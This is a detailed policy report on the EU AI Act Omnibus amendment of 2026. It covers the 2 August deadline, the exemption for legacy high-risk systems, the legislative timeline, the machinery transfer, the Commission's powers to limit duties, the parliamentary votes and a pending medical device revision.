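Some rules, including the duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes, were going to start on 2 August whatever happened to the Omnibus. According to PPC Land's *Brussels AI Act talks collapse but the August 2026 deadline holds*, the AI Office would also gain its full enforcement powers over new general-purpose models that day. The duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form was due to start then too, and without an amendment generative AI systems already on the market would have had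 no extra time to comply.

### What would have applied without an amendment

A company launching a stand-alone high-risk system after 2 August would have had to meet every requirement without harmonised standards to follow. *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (longform.social, 2026), a repost of a Computerworld article, cites a law firm's warning that the full set of standards might not be available before December 2026. By October only one standard had appeared.

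Most providers could still have assessed their own systems, but they would have had to show that their data were representative and their human oversight effective without the legal presumption of compliance that comes from following a harmonised standard. Providers of biometric systems, however, may assess themselves under Article 43(1) only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications. With neither available, they would have needed a notified body.

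Article 99 allows fines for breaches of the main high-risk duties of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A hiring-software company with a turnover of €10 million would have risked at most €300,000, and one with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. Authorities could also have fined employers that used a system without following the rules for deployers.

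Many countries were not ready to impose such fines. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Computerworld that there would be no enforcement where the responsible authorities were not in place. She added that governments could set them up quickly and that some had already named theirs. A company selling across the EU might therefore have faced enforcement in some countries but not in others.

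The duties would have applied even where nobody was enforcing them. An authority that started work in November could still have asked why a system on sale since September had no technical documentation. Large customers, such as banks and employers, would probably have asked for a declaration of conformity sooner, before signing a contract. Most companies faced little risk of a fine in the first few months, but they may have faced a significant risk of losing sales.

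### The exemption for systems already on the market

Many systems would have been exempt from the rules due to apply on 2 August even if the reform had failed for good. The original Article 111(2), reproduced in *Article 111, EU AI Act*, exempted systems that were on the market or in use before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. The exemption applied to "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers. A private employer could therefore have kept using its existing hiring software without taking on the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

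Advice to companies often left this out. Angene, for instance, told employers to keep preparing for 2 August but did not mention that the software they already used might be exempt.

According to the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the law has not fully settled which changes to a system end the exemption. The firm's guide to Article 111(2), *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, lists new system architecture, adjustments to the operating software and structural changes to how a system works as changes that might end it.

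Under a recital of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines. SRD Rechtsanwälte thinks the criteria for the two are not fully identical. The definition is also hard to apply to older systems, because it depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in its original conformity assessment, which a system from before the deadline would normally not have had. The recital also covers changes in a system's intended purpose, while the article mentions only changes in its design. If an employer had started using an unchanged recruitment tool to choose whom to promote, the two texts could have led to different conclusions about whether that was a significant change.

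It was also unclear whether the exemption covered new copies of an old product, such as a program first sold to one employer in July and then to another in September. The original article did not specify whether "systems" meant a product line or each copy, and EU product law usually treats each unit separately. The Commission had proposed to settle the question in the sellers' favour, but that clarification was part of the Omnibus, which had not been adopted.

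Critics of the postponement disliked the exemption most of all. Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green, called it "a loophole" in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory feared that companies would rush risky systems onto the market to avoid the cost of compliance. The original deadline created the same incentive, but after 28 April companies had only three months to act on it, compared with nineteen under the postponement. If the reform had failed, fewer systems would therefore have qualified for the exemption, as these critics wanted.

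### One CV-screening tool, three cases

Suppose a company makes a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants by predicted job performance. This is profiling, so the company cannot argue that the tool falls outside the high-risk category because it performs only a narrow task. The company's obligations depend on when it sells the tool and when it changes it. The table compares what the company's position would have been under the original date with its position since 27 July.

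| What the company does | If the original date had stood | Under the amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the tool from June 2026 and leaves the design unchanged | Exempt, as are the employers using it; doubt about copies sold after 2 August | Exempt, including later copies of the same type and model |
| First sells the tool in September 2026 | Must comply in full from the first sale; employers have the deployers' duties | Exempt unless the design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027 |
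| Sells the tool from June and replaces its ranking model in October 2026 | If the change is significant, the exemption ends and the new version must comply in full | Exempt, because the change comes before 2 December 2027 |

Under the original date, a September launch would have been expensive because the company would have needed a risk management process, documented training data, a quality management system, a conformity assessment, a CE marking and an entry in the EU database before its first sale. A competitor that had launched an almost identical tool in June would have needed none of these, and neither would its customers.

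Suppose the company discovered that its tool ranked women too low and replaced the model in October to correct this. If the change were significant, the repaired tool would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, although the faulty one did not. The exemption therefore gives the company a reason to leave an old design alone, though discrimination law would still give it a strong reason to fix the tool.

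The amended Article 111(2) ties its cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules instead of a fixed date, so the cut-off moved with those rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) dates their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Laura Caroli, using hiring software as her example, told Soares in April that a system sold before the new date "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its provider substantially alters it later.

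### Could anyone have stopped the clock?

The Commission had no power to move the deadline itself. Article 97(2) of the Act lists the provisions that the Commission may supplement or amend by delegated act. Article 113, which sets the start dates, is not on the list as it appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds two powers to the original.

The Commission also could not have suspended enforcement, because national authorities supervise most stand-alone systems and answer to their own governments and courts. It could have published guidance recommending patience, or declined to open infringement proceedings against countries that were slow to act. Either step would have lowered the risk of a fine. But a company selling a non-compliant tool would still have been breaking the law, and a national authority that disagreed with the Commission could have acted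 against the company.

In *EU AI Act Omnibus*, Schawinski (2026) nevertheless expected the Commission to issue "forbearance or transitional guidance" if the deadline passed without a deal. He also thought a deal later in the summer might apply retrospectively. His post, published on the blog of Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, gives no legal basis for either idea. It also wrongly names Lithuania, rather than Ireland, as the next country to chair the Council.

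Parliament and the Council might have been able to backdate a late amendment, but doing so would have been legally risky. In its 1979 *Racke* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a measure may take effect before its publication only in exceptional cases, when its purpose requires this and it respects the legitimate expectations of the people affected. Backdated relief is easier to defend than a backdated duty, because it does not punish a company for something that was legal at the time. But job applicants would have lost protection that had already begun, and companies that had paid to comply on time would have had reason to complain.

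Backdating would also have come too late for planning, because a company deciding in August whether to launch a CV-screening tool could not have relied on a law that might pass in October. Law firms did not encourage clients to count on backdating. Angene wrote that without formal adoption before 2 August, the original provisions would "take effect from that date as originally drafted".

### The scenarios people discussed

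iubenda's *AI Omnibus trilogue collapses* describes four possible outcomes, which it attributes to an analysis by the privacy association IAPP: a narrower deal in May, a broader one after Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July, a technical workaround, or no agreement. Schawinski gave rough odds for a similar list. He put a deal in May at about 50 per cent, a deal in the third quarter at 25 per cent, and a stalemate at 10 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent went to a split, in which legislators would pass the agreed parts and deal with industrial AI separately.

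On those figures, there was about a one in three chance that no postponement would be in force by 2 August, since either a summer deal or a stalemate would have had that result. The odds were guesses, but Schawinski correctly predicted the most likely compromise, in which some product categories would leave Section A and others would stay.

A deal under Ireland's presidency would have been much worse for sellers of stand-alone systems than it appeared from the lists. The actual law entered into force 81 days after the deal. At that pace, an agreement on 1 July would have taken effect on 20 September. The rules would have applied for the seven weeks from 2 August, and any tool launched in that time would have had to comply or rely on backdated relief.

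Casovan found it hard to imagine the talks lasting that long, because the two sides already agreed on so much. She called the answer "complicated" when asked whether companies should stop planning for an extension, but most other advisers were more direct.

### What advisers recommended and what companies did

Almost all the published advice was to plan for 2 August. Conventus Law told companies that had paused their work in late 2025 to restart at once and to treat any relief as a bonus. Neil Shah of the research company Counterpoint told Computerworld that heads of IT should treat the summer as "a hard deadline". PPC Land reported that Giulio Coraggio, a partner at DLA Piper, saw waiting as a regulatory risk in itself.

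Coraggio advised companies to start by finding out where they were using AI, then work out which uses might be high-risk and set up internal controls, even if these were imperfect at first. Schawinski suggested a similar order, in which companies would list their systems in the first week and compare them against Articles 9 to 15 within a month. He also warned companies to recheck any system they had classed as exempt because they expected the Omnibus to narrow the high-risk list.

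SRD Rechtsanwälte advised companies that hoped to use the exemption to document, before the cut-off date, how their system worked, including its training data, typical inputs and outputs, decision thresholds and technical setup. It also advised them to review every change after that date, even apparently minor ones. A company that sold its CV-screening tool in June would need such a record to prove that the version on sale in November had the same design.

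Most of these advisers earn money from compliance work, so they had an interest in urging companies to act quickly. Their advice still made sense for early steps such as listing AI systems, since a list costs little and companies would need one by December 2027 anyway. It was weaker for expensive work such as a complete conformity file, because standards published later might require different tests. Conventus Law also conceded that a company starting from nothing could not realistically be ready by August, so such a company had little to gain from rushing.

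There is little evidence of what companies did beyond advisers' impressions, none of which include numbers. Coraggio reported that clients kept asking him whether to wait or act. PPC Land described some organisations preparing for August while others waited for a political signal. Conventus Law wrote that compliance programmes had been "quietly recalibrated" to the later dates since November 2025.

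The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak said that companies which "did their homework now face regulatory chaos", Bracy reports. Those companies did not know which text would apply, but they were in the best position if the August date held. They had more to lose from the postponement, which gave competitors that had done nothing another sixteen months.

### From deal to law with six days to spare

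Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that negotiators reached a deal at 4.30 a.m. on 7 May, which she judged "just barely" early enough to replace the August deadline. The deal removed most of the political risk, but it still had to become law. In *Omnibus agreement*, Linklaters expected publication in June or July and thought the law might not enter into force until August.

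The table shows the steps that followed. The dates for Coreper's approval and the committee vote come from Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026), and the later dates come from the regulation.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days left before 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | 87 |
| 13 May | Coreper approves it | 81 |
| 2 June | Planned vote in Parliament's committees | 61 |
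| 16 June | Parliament approves the text in plenary | 47 |
| 29 June | Council adopts the law | 34 |
| 8 July | Both institutions sign it | 25 |
| 24 July | Official Journal publishes it | 9 |
| 27 July | Law enters into force | 6 |

The Council saved time by not waiting for a meeting of digital ministers. The ambassadors cleared the text on 24 June, and the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted it five days later at a meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs. Any group of ministers can adopt a law that the governments have already agreed on.

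At signature, 25 days remained before the deadline, and 16 of them passed before publication. iubenda's *AI Omnibus adopted* had reported that publication was likely between 18 and 25 July, so it came near the end of that range.

The margin depended on a clause that brought the amendment into force on the third day after publication. It could be published as late as 30 July and still enter into force on 2 August, in time to replace the old start date. EU laws enter into force twenty days after publication unless they set another date. Under that rule, a law published on 24 July would have taken effect on 13 August, eleven days after the deadline. The legislators chose the shorter period "as a matter of urgency", according to a recital in the amending regulation.

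The date of the third trilogue also mattered. Angene and Schawinski had both expected it on 13 May, a week later than it actually began. If the deal had come on 13 May and the remaining steps had still taken 81 days, the law would have entered into force on 2 August. But a later deal might not have delayed Parliament's vote, because Parliament votes in fixed sessions and might still have managed the one in mid-June. If it had missed that session, the next was in early July, which would have left about three weeks for the Council vote, signatures and publication.

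## What did the deal of 7 May change?

The deal of 7 May took one of the twelve laws in Section A, the Machinery Regulation, out of the AI Act's direct rules. The Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law instead. The other eleven laws, which cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, remain in Section A, but the Commission can limit individual AI Act duties where the product's own law protects people equally well. The deal also narrowed the range of AI components that count as high-risk.

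### The third trilogue

The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal early on 7 May, after nine hours, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's co-rapporteur for the internal market committee, called the talks "a major battle". She said Parliament had wanted to move twelve laws, but "the Council has only accepted the machinery regulation".

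Agence Europe describes the transfer of machinery as a key German demand. Kokalari denied that it was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained about confusing rules for machines. Companies outside Germany did have that complaint, but no government other than Germany's is known to have argued for moving laws.

The Council gave up the principle it had defended since March, that no law should leave Section A. After the April talks, Cyprus asked the ambassadors how much further it could go, and the final law contains something from every option that went beyond the April offer. The Commission has a deadline for limiting duplicated duties (option B), it can limit more of them (option C), and the machinery law leaves Section A (option D). The final law also includes five of the six changes that Cyprus offered on 28 April. It omits the sixth, which would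 have spared providers from identifying risks that their system's purpose plainly does not pose, and Article 9 on risk management is unchanged.

Parliament gave up the other eleven laws. It also lost the twelve safeguard articles in its March text.

On smaller points, the two sides compromised or traded concessions. Existing AI generators must start marking their output by 2 December 2026, a date between Parliament's in November and the Council's in February. National regulatory sandboxes must open by 2 August 2027, four months before the deadline in the Council's mandate. Parliament kept a duty for companies to support their staff's AI literacy, and the Council kept the single application procedure for bodies that want to assess products under both the AI Act and a sectoral law.

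### How machinery law takes over

The amending regulation deletes machinery from Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. AI in machinery can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Articles 8 to 15 no longer apply to it directly.

The Commission must instead adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists the health and safety requirements machines must meet before sale. The new requirements must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and of four other articles, which cover quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules start for products still in Section A.

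This arrangement is much firmer than the one for cars and aircraft, which sets the Commission no deadline. For machinery, the Commission has to act and ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. The final law could also bring more of the AI Act into machinery law than Parliament had proposed, because Parliament's safeguard in March covered only Articles 8 to 15.

But Parliament's safeguard would have worked automatically, while the new one depends on the Commission finishing on time. If the delegated acts are late, makers of machines with high-risk AI will only have to meet existing machinery law, which has no rule on representative training data. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would therefore have to adopt the requirements by early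 April 2028, which would leave makers little time to redesign anything.

The scope of the new requirements is uncertain too. Like Parliament's text, the regulation does not define which parts of the AI Act are "relevant". The Commission can add only health and safety requirements, so protections that have little to do with injury, such as checks for discrimination, may be hard to include.

Machinery makers do not have to wait for new standards, because standards written for the AI Act will count under machinery law until that law has its own.

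The transfer also means that the notified bodies that inspect machinery no longer need designation under the AI Act. The Act's new list of codes for what notified bodies may assess has no code for machinery. Machinery law will therefore determine whether the people who inspect a robot must understand machine learning.

### Relief for the eleven laws that stayed

For the remaining Section A products, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. It may do so only if the product's own law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and if the limit does not lower the overall level of protection under the Act. The second condition matters if the Commission limits several duties for one product, since each limit might look harmless on its own.

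The Commission has to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify which AI systems benefit, which duties it limits, how far and under what conditions. A toy maker cannot decide for itself that toy safety law is good enough and ignore part of the AI Act.

The signed regulation provides for delegated acts under this mechanism, but early reports by Agence Europe and Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, referred to implementing acts. So did the Council's press release on the final adoption, which EEAS reproduces. The difference is important because either Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act, and VDMA had asked for delegated acts in April.

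The two institutions have three months to object to a limit under Article 2(13), and either can extend that period by three more. If the Commission acts on the last permitted day and one of them asks for the extension, companies will not know which duties they can drop until early February 2028, six months before the rules start.

Three other changes are meant to reduce duplicated work:

- By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on how to combine risk management, quality management and paperwork under the AI Act with the same tasks under sectoral law.
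- The Commission must ask the European standards bodies for standards that cover the AI Act and a sectoral law together. The bodies have no deadline for writing them.
- A maker does not have to hire a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI, though it still needs AI standards or common specifications to assess the product itself.

The last of these will be of little use to a toy maker in 2028 if the standards are still not ready.

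### A narrower definition of "safety component"

The original Act did not define the "safety function" of a component. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. As before, a component whose failure would endanger them also counts as a safety component.

Three new paragraphs in Article 6 refine the test, much as Cyprus had offered in April. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or quality control, and paragraph 1b includes it again if its failure would endanger health and safety. A system that controls how hard a lift brakes is therefore a safety component, even if its maker advertises it as making the ride smoother.

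Because of paragraph 1b, a company cannot escape the high-risk rules just by describing its product as a convenience. However, paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, while the general definition also covers danger to property. A program that tunes an industrial boiler to save fuel is therefore probably not a safety component if a fault could ruin the boiler without hurting anyone.

Paragraph 1c keeps the April exclusion for products that need an outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference, but drops Cyprus's condition that the interference must not affect cybersecurity. The paragraph also removes some of the overlap that might have remained for machines with wireless equipment.

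### What the makers of the robot and the diagnostic tool now owe

The camera and model that stop a robot arm when a person approaches are still a safety component, because they are meant to prevent injuries. If machinery law requires an outside body to assess them, they are also still high-risk. From January 2027 the robot maker must comply with the Machinery Regulation, including its rules on recording safety decisions. From August 2028, if the Commission meets its deadline, the maker must also meet the new AI requirements in that regulation. These should cover representative training images, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and incident reporting.

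The robot maker will therefore do much of the work the AI Act would have required, but under one law with one set of definitions. If it breaches machinery law, it will face national penalties instead of the AI Act's fines. The maker's notified body loses the AI Act's explicit right to demand the training data or examine the model. The factory that buys the robot has no duties under the AI Act to supervise it, keep its logs or tell workers about it.

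It is unclear whether robots already on sale in August 2028 will have to meet the new requirements in machinery law. The AI Act exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly, but only from its own requirements. The amending regulation creates no matching exemption from the new machinery requirements, so the Commission may have to address the question in its delegated acts.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the outcome is different for the company that sells software for finding cancer in scans. If its tool needs an outside assessment under medical device law, as most diagnostic software does, Articles 8 to 15 apply directly from 2 August 2028. The notified body will check the tool and the company's quality management against both laws in one procedure. Bodies that already inspect medical devices can do this if an authority has verified their independence and AI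 competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The narrower definition of a safety component does not help the company, because its software is itself the regulated product.

Article 2(13) may help the maker more. The Commission could find that medical device law protects patients as well as the AI Act does on risk management or technical documentation, and let the maker follow only medical device law on that point. It would struggle to reach the same conclusion about training data, because medical device law has no equivalent rule. The hospital's duties will remain whatever the Commission decides, since they are in Article 26 and the power to limit duties stops at Article 25.

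The company also gains in ways that do not depend on the Commission's view of medical device law. If it is small or medium-sized, it can file its technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and may be able to simplify parts of its quality management. It can already use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, where strictly necessary to check whether the tool misses more tumours in some groups than in others.

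If the tool also decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, it falls under Annex III as well. Under the final law, its maker then follows the procedure in medical device law. The regulation does not specify which start date applies to a system that is high-risk by both routes, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier one, 2 December 2027.

### The rest of the package

The table compares the result with what each side wanted before the April talks.

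| Issue | Parliament | Council | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same | Same |
| Annex I | Move all twelve Section A laws to Section B | Move none | Machinery moves; duties for the other eleven can be limited |
| Nudification ban | Yes, except for systems with effective safeguards | Yes, also covering child sexual abuse material | Covers both kinds of material, with a test for safeguards; from 2 December 2026 |
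| Marking by existing AI generators | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Companies support it | Companies' duty ends | Companies support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Keep, with less information | Same | Kept, with two entries removed |
| AI Office | Few exceptions for national authorities; adequate resources | Many exceptions | Several exceptions; adequate resources |

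The nudification ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It became a priority after users of the Grok chatbot created millions of sexual deepfakes within a few days early in the year, according to Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026). The tests for providers and users closely follow April's preliminary text. A general image generator with good filters on requests and outputs is therefore legal even if someone occasionally gets around them, though its provider must correct any misuse it learns of. The negotiators settled April's argument over definitions by including exposed breasts and buttocks among intimate parts, and left out cartoons and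 edits that do not make an image more revealing. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026).

Under the new deadline, providers of existing AI generators had four months from 2 August to meet the marking requirement. The Council's press release and several reports gave the extension as three months, but it is four months in the regulation.

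Providers that consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter them in the EU's public database and state which exemption they rely on. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the systems are on sale. Authorities can ask for the provider's full assessment.

The governments kept many of the exceptions they had wanted to the AI Office's powers. The Office alone supervises two groups of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. In the first group, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also still supervise employers that merely use a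 chatbot from a big model developer.

Where the AI Office is in charge, it can inspect premises, order access to a system, impose fines and add daily penalties until a company cooperates. If a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, the Office must answer within four months. Parliament also obtained a clause requiring that the Office have adequate resources, but the funding is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, and the clause guarantees no particular sum.

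### The votes

Parliament's two responsible committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The deal received 146 fewer votes in favour than Parliament's negotiating position had in March.

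Groups on the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's roll call. Of these, 62 came from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), 51 from Patriots for Europe and 22 from Europe of Sovereign Nations, all of whose voting members abstained. The centre-right EPP voted almost unanimously in favour, along with 114 Social Democrats, 57 members of the liberal group Renew and 35 Greens. The main opposition came from The Left, which cast 31 of its 41 votes against.

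The law passed with the traditional centrist majority, although the Greens had accused the EPP of relying on the far right to stop the April talks. The EPP, the Social Democrats and Renew together supplied 338 votes, more than half of those cast.

The ECR's Piotr Müller announced during the debate that his group would abstain because the law did not simplify enough, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The group had supported an earlier compromise as "a necessary but insufficient step" in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, a press release that appears to date from March. It then tabled amendments for the June vote. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* reports that they would have confirmed that the Act does not cover research and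 testing before a system goes on the market, and would have tied high-risk status to a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted on them because the compromise had majority support.

Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations also wanted more simplification. The Patriots went further than abstaining and asked Parliament to reject the deal, but they lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Renew had the same complaint but mostly voted for the deal.

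The Greens and The Left objected for the opposite reason. Pisonero Hernández reports that they thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had never needed to reopen the AI Act, though both welcomed the nudification ban. Most Greens still voted for the law, while nine abstained and two voted against it.

Votes also differed by nationality. Of the 73 French members who took part, 57 abstained and only seven voted in favour, while German members backed the law by 66 to 11, with 13 abstentions.

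### Reactions to the deal

Bracy reports that the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery exemption but called the deal a "missed opportunity" for medical devices. It argued that 95 per cent of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized and would still face two overlapping laws. The simplified forms and Article 2(13) could reduce that burden, but a small company planning a product for 2028 does not yet know what the Commission will let it leave out.

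CCIA Europe, whose members include the largest American technology companies, also spoke of a missed opportunity and called the postponement the "bare minimum". The main concession to industry, the machinery transfer, mainly benefits manufacturers and did little for CCIA Europe's members, whose interests mostly lie elsewhere. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) nevertheless reported that critics saw Europe giving in to Big Tech, and the postponement does help large software companies.

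The European consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal removed important protections. According to Köver, it feared that the Commission could later deregulate further by taking more AI systems out of the Act without a new law. The power in Article 2(13) is narrower than BEUC feared. It lets the Commission limit particular duties where another law protects people equally well, but not move a whole product to Section B. BEUC's concern is more convincing if it is about how strictly the Commission will judge whether protection is equal. BEUC did support the registration duty and the earlier date for marking AI-generated content.

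Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance criticised the nudification ban for covering only "identifiable" people. She feared that this would create loopholes in enforcement, since a company could dispute whether an image shows a particular person. The ban's other central criterion is that the person shown did not consent, which experts had long called for.

For trade unions, the deal confirmed part of the German Trade Union Confederation's March warning. The Commission has to add several of the manufacturer's duties to machinery law, but not the employer's duties towards people who work beside the machines.

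Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss in the European Parliament, called the changes positive but told Bracy that such "minor steps will not solve the structural problems" of EU digital law. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) was harsher in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is too strong for machinery makers, who are no longer directly subject to the AI Act. It is fairer for companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software. They gained sixteen months and some lighter paperwork, but in December 2027 they will have to meet almost the same core requirements on risk management, data and human oversight as before.

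## Could more products still be moved out of the AI Act?

More products could still be moved out of the AI Act's direct rules, and medical devices are the most likely to be next. After the deal of 7 May, Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the EU's separate revision of its medical device laws to become the main forum for the unresolved dispute. Parliament's health committee and the Council both adopted positions on that revision in early December 2026. Makers of other Section A products may get partial relief from the Commission, which also has to write the new AI requirements for machinery.

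| Route | What it could change | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of medical device law | Move medical and in vitro diagnostic devices to Section B | Parliament and Council | Trilogues still to come |
| Delegated acts under Article 2(13) | Limit individual AI Act duties for Section A products | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Delegated acts on machinery | Set the AI requirements in machinery law | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
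| Another amendment of the AI Act | Anything, including Annex I and the start dates | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | No date |

### The medical device revision

The Commission proposed the revision on 16 December 2025, four weeks after the Omnibus. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for Parliament's research service, reports that it followed an evaluation that attributed unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients to the existing rules. Most of the proposal does not concern AI, but it would move the two medical device laws to Section B, which the Council refused to do in the Omnibus.

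Industry turned to this proposed revision as soon as the Omnibus talks ended. MedTech Europe, the medical technology association, complained that the Council's preference for parallel requirements had prevailed and called the revision "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

Government experts began going through the proposal article by article on 23 March. In a progress report prepared for June, the Council of the European Union recorded that governments welcomed the proposal but that it needed more work. Health ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee has adopted its position. Trilogues can begin once the plenary has cleared it.

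The committee's and the Council's positions both seem to keep some relief from the AI Act, though the evidence is indirect. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, had warned in its press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (30 September 2026) that the reform might also take medical devices out of the AI Act. It criticised exemptions from the AI Act after the committee's vote, and in *Medizinprodukte* it objected to lower AI safety requirements in the Council's position. The testing companies have a commercial interest in strict rules, but they would have had little reason to protest if both institutions had deleted the AI clause.

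If the Council has accepted lighter AI rules for medical devices, its position has changed a lot since April, when the ambassadors almost unanimously opposed even a partial transfer. But in April the governments had a few weeks to judge the effect on twelve laws, while their health experts have had a year to examine two. Health ministers may also worry more than digital ministers about hospitals running short of devices.

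For the company that sells software for finding cancer in scans, the timing of any change to Annex I is crucial. If the change takes effect before 2 August 2028, Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act will never apply directly to its software. If it takes effect in 2029, the company will have to comply with those articles for some months and then switch to whatever the device laws require.

The uncertainty also affects the notified bodies that inspect such software. They have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and a body that expects medical devices to leave Section A has a reason to wait. Fewer than half of the medical device bodies had planned to apply. If many wait and medical devices then stay in Section A, device makers will have trouble finding a notified body in August 2028.

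Patients would lose less protection if the medical device laws required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements by a fixed date, as it must for machinery.

The reform could also take products out of the high-risk category without changing Annex I, because Article 6(1) covers only products that need an outside assessment. TÜV-Verband expects both the committee's and the Council's texts to lead to fewer independent checks. If the reform let makers of some diagnostic software assess it themselves, that software would stop being high-risk unless its use appears in Annex III. TÜV-Verband would prefer to reduce testing and costs for manufacturers with a record of high quality. The AI in their products would stay high-risk as long as an outside body still assessed those products.

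The planned revision of the New Legislative Framework, the common design behind the Section A laws, could have the same effect on more products. Moving a law to Section B would require amending Annex I, but letting more manufacturers assess their own products would be enough to shrink the high-risk category.

### Limiting one duty at a time

The Commission's power under Article 2(13) covers all eleven remaining Section A laws, but the equivalence test is open to interpretation. The sectoral law must offer equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", and many AI Act duties protect all three. For example, medical device law already requires the cancer software's maker to manage the risk of missed tumours, but the AI Act's risk management rule also covers discrimination. On a loose reading of "or", equal protection of health would be enough for the Commission to set aside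 the whole rule. That would be hard to reconcile with the condition on overall protection.

A stricter reading fits the text better, because the Commission may limit a duty only "to the extent that" the other law matches it. Under it, the Commission could remove the part about patient safety and leave the part about discrimination. The company would then still need a risk management process under the AI Act, so it would save much less work than industry hopes.

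The recitals of the amending law also support different conclusions. Recital 5 accepts that product laws can sometimes protect people as well as the AI Act does, while recital 37 describes the Act as complementing those laws "without duplicating them". If the Act never duplicated them, Article 2(13) would have no purpose. Still, an opponent of a generous delegated act could quote recital 37 against it.

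The legislators have already settled part of the question for cybersecurity. Under the new Article 42(3), an AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This does not help the maker of the cancer software, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

Blocking a delegated act is difficult. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so every absence and abstention helps the Commission. The Council can object only if at least 20 of the 27 governments agree, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Neither institution can amend the act. The left of Parliament would need many votes from the centre or the right to stop a limit it considered too generous, but the right mostly wanted more simplification.

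Parliament and the Council have other means of control. Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time, though this would not affect acts already in force. They also receive the documents for a draft act at the same time as the governments' experts, and their own experts can attend the preparatory meetings. An institution or a government could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul an act that failed the equivalence test.

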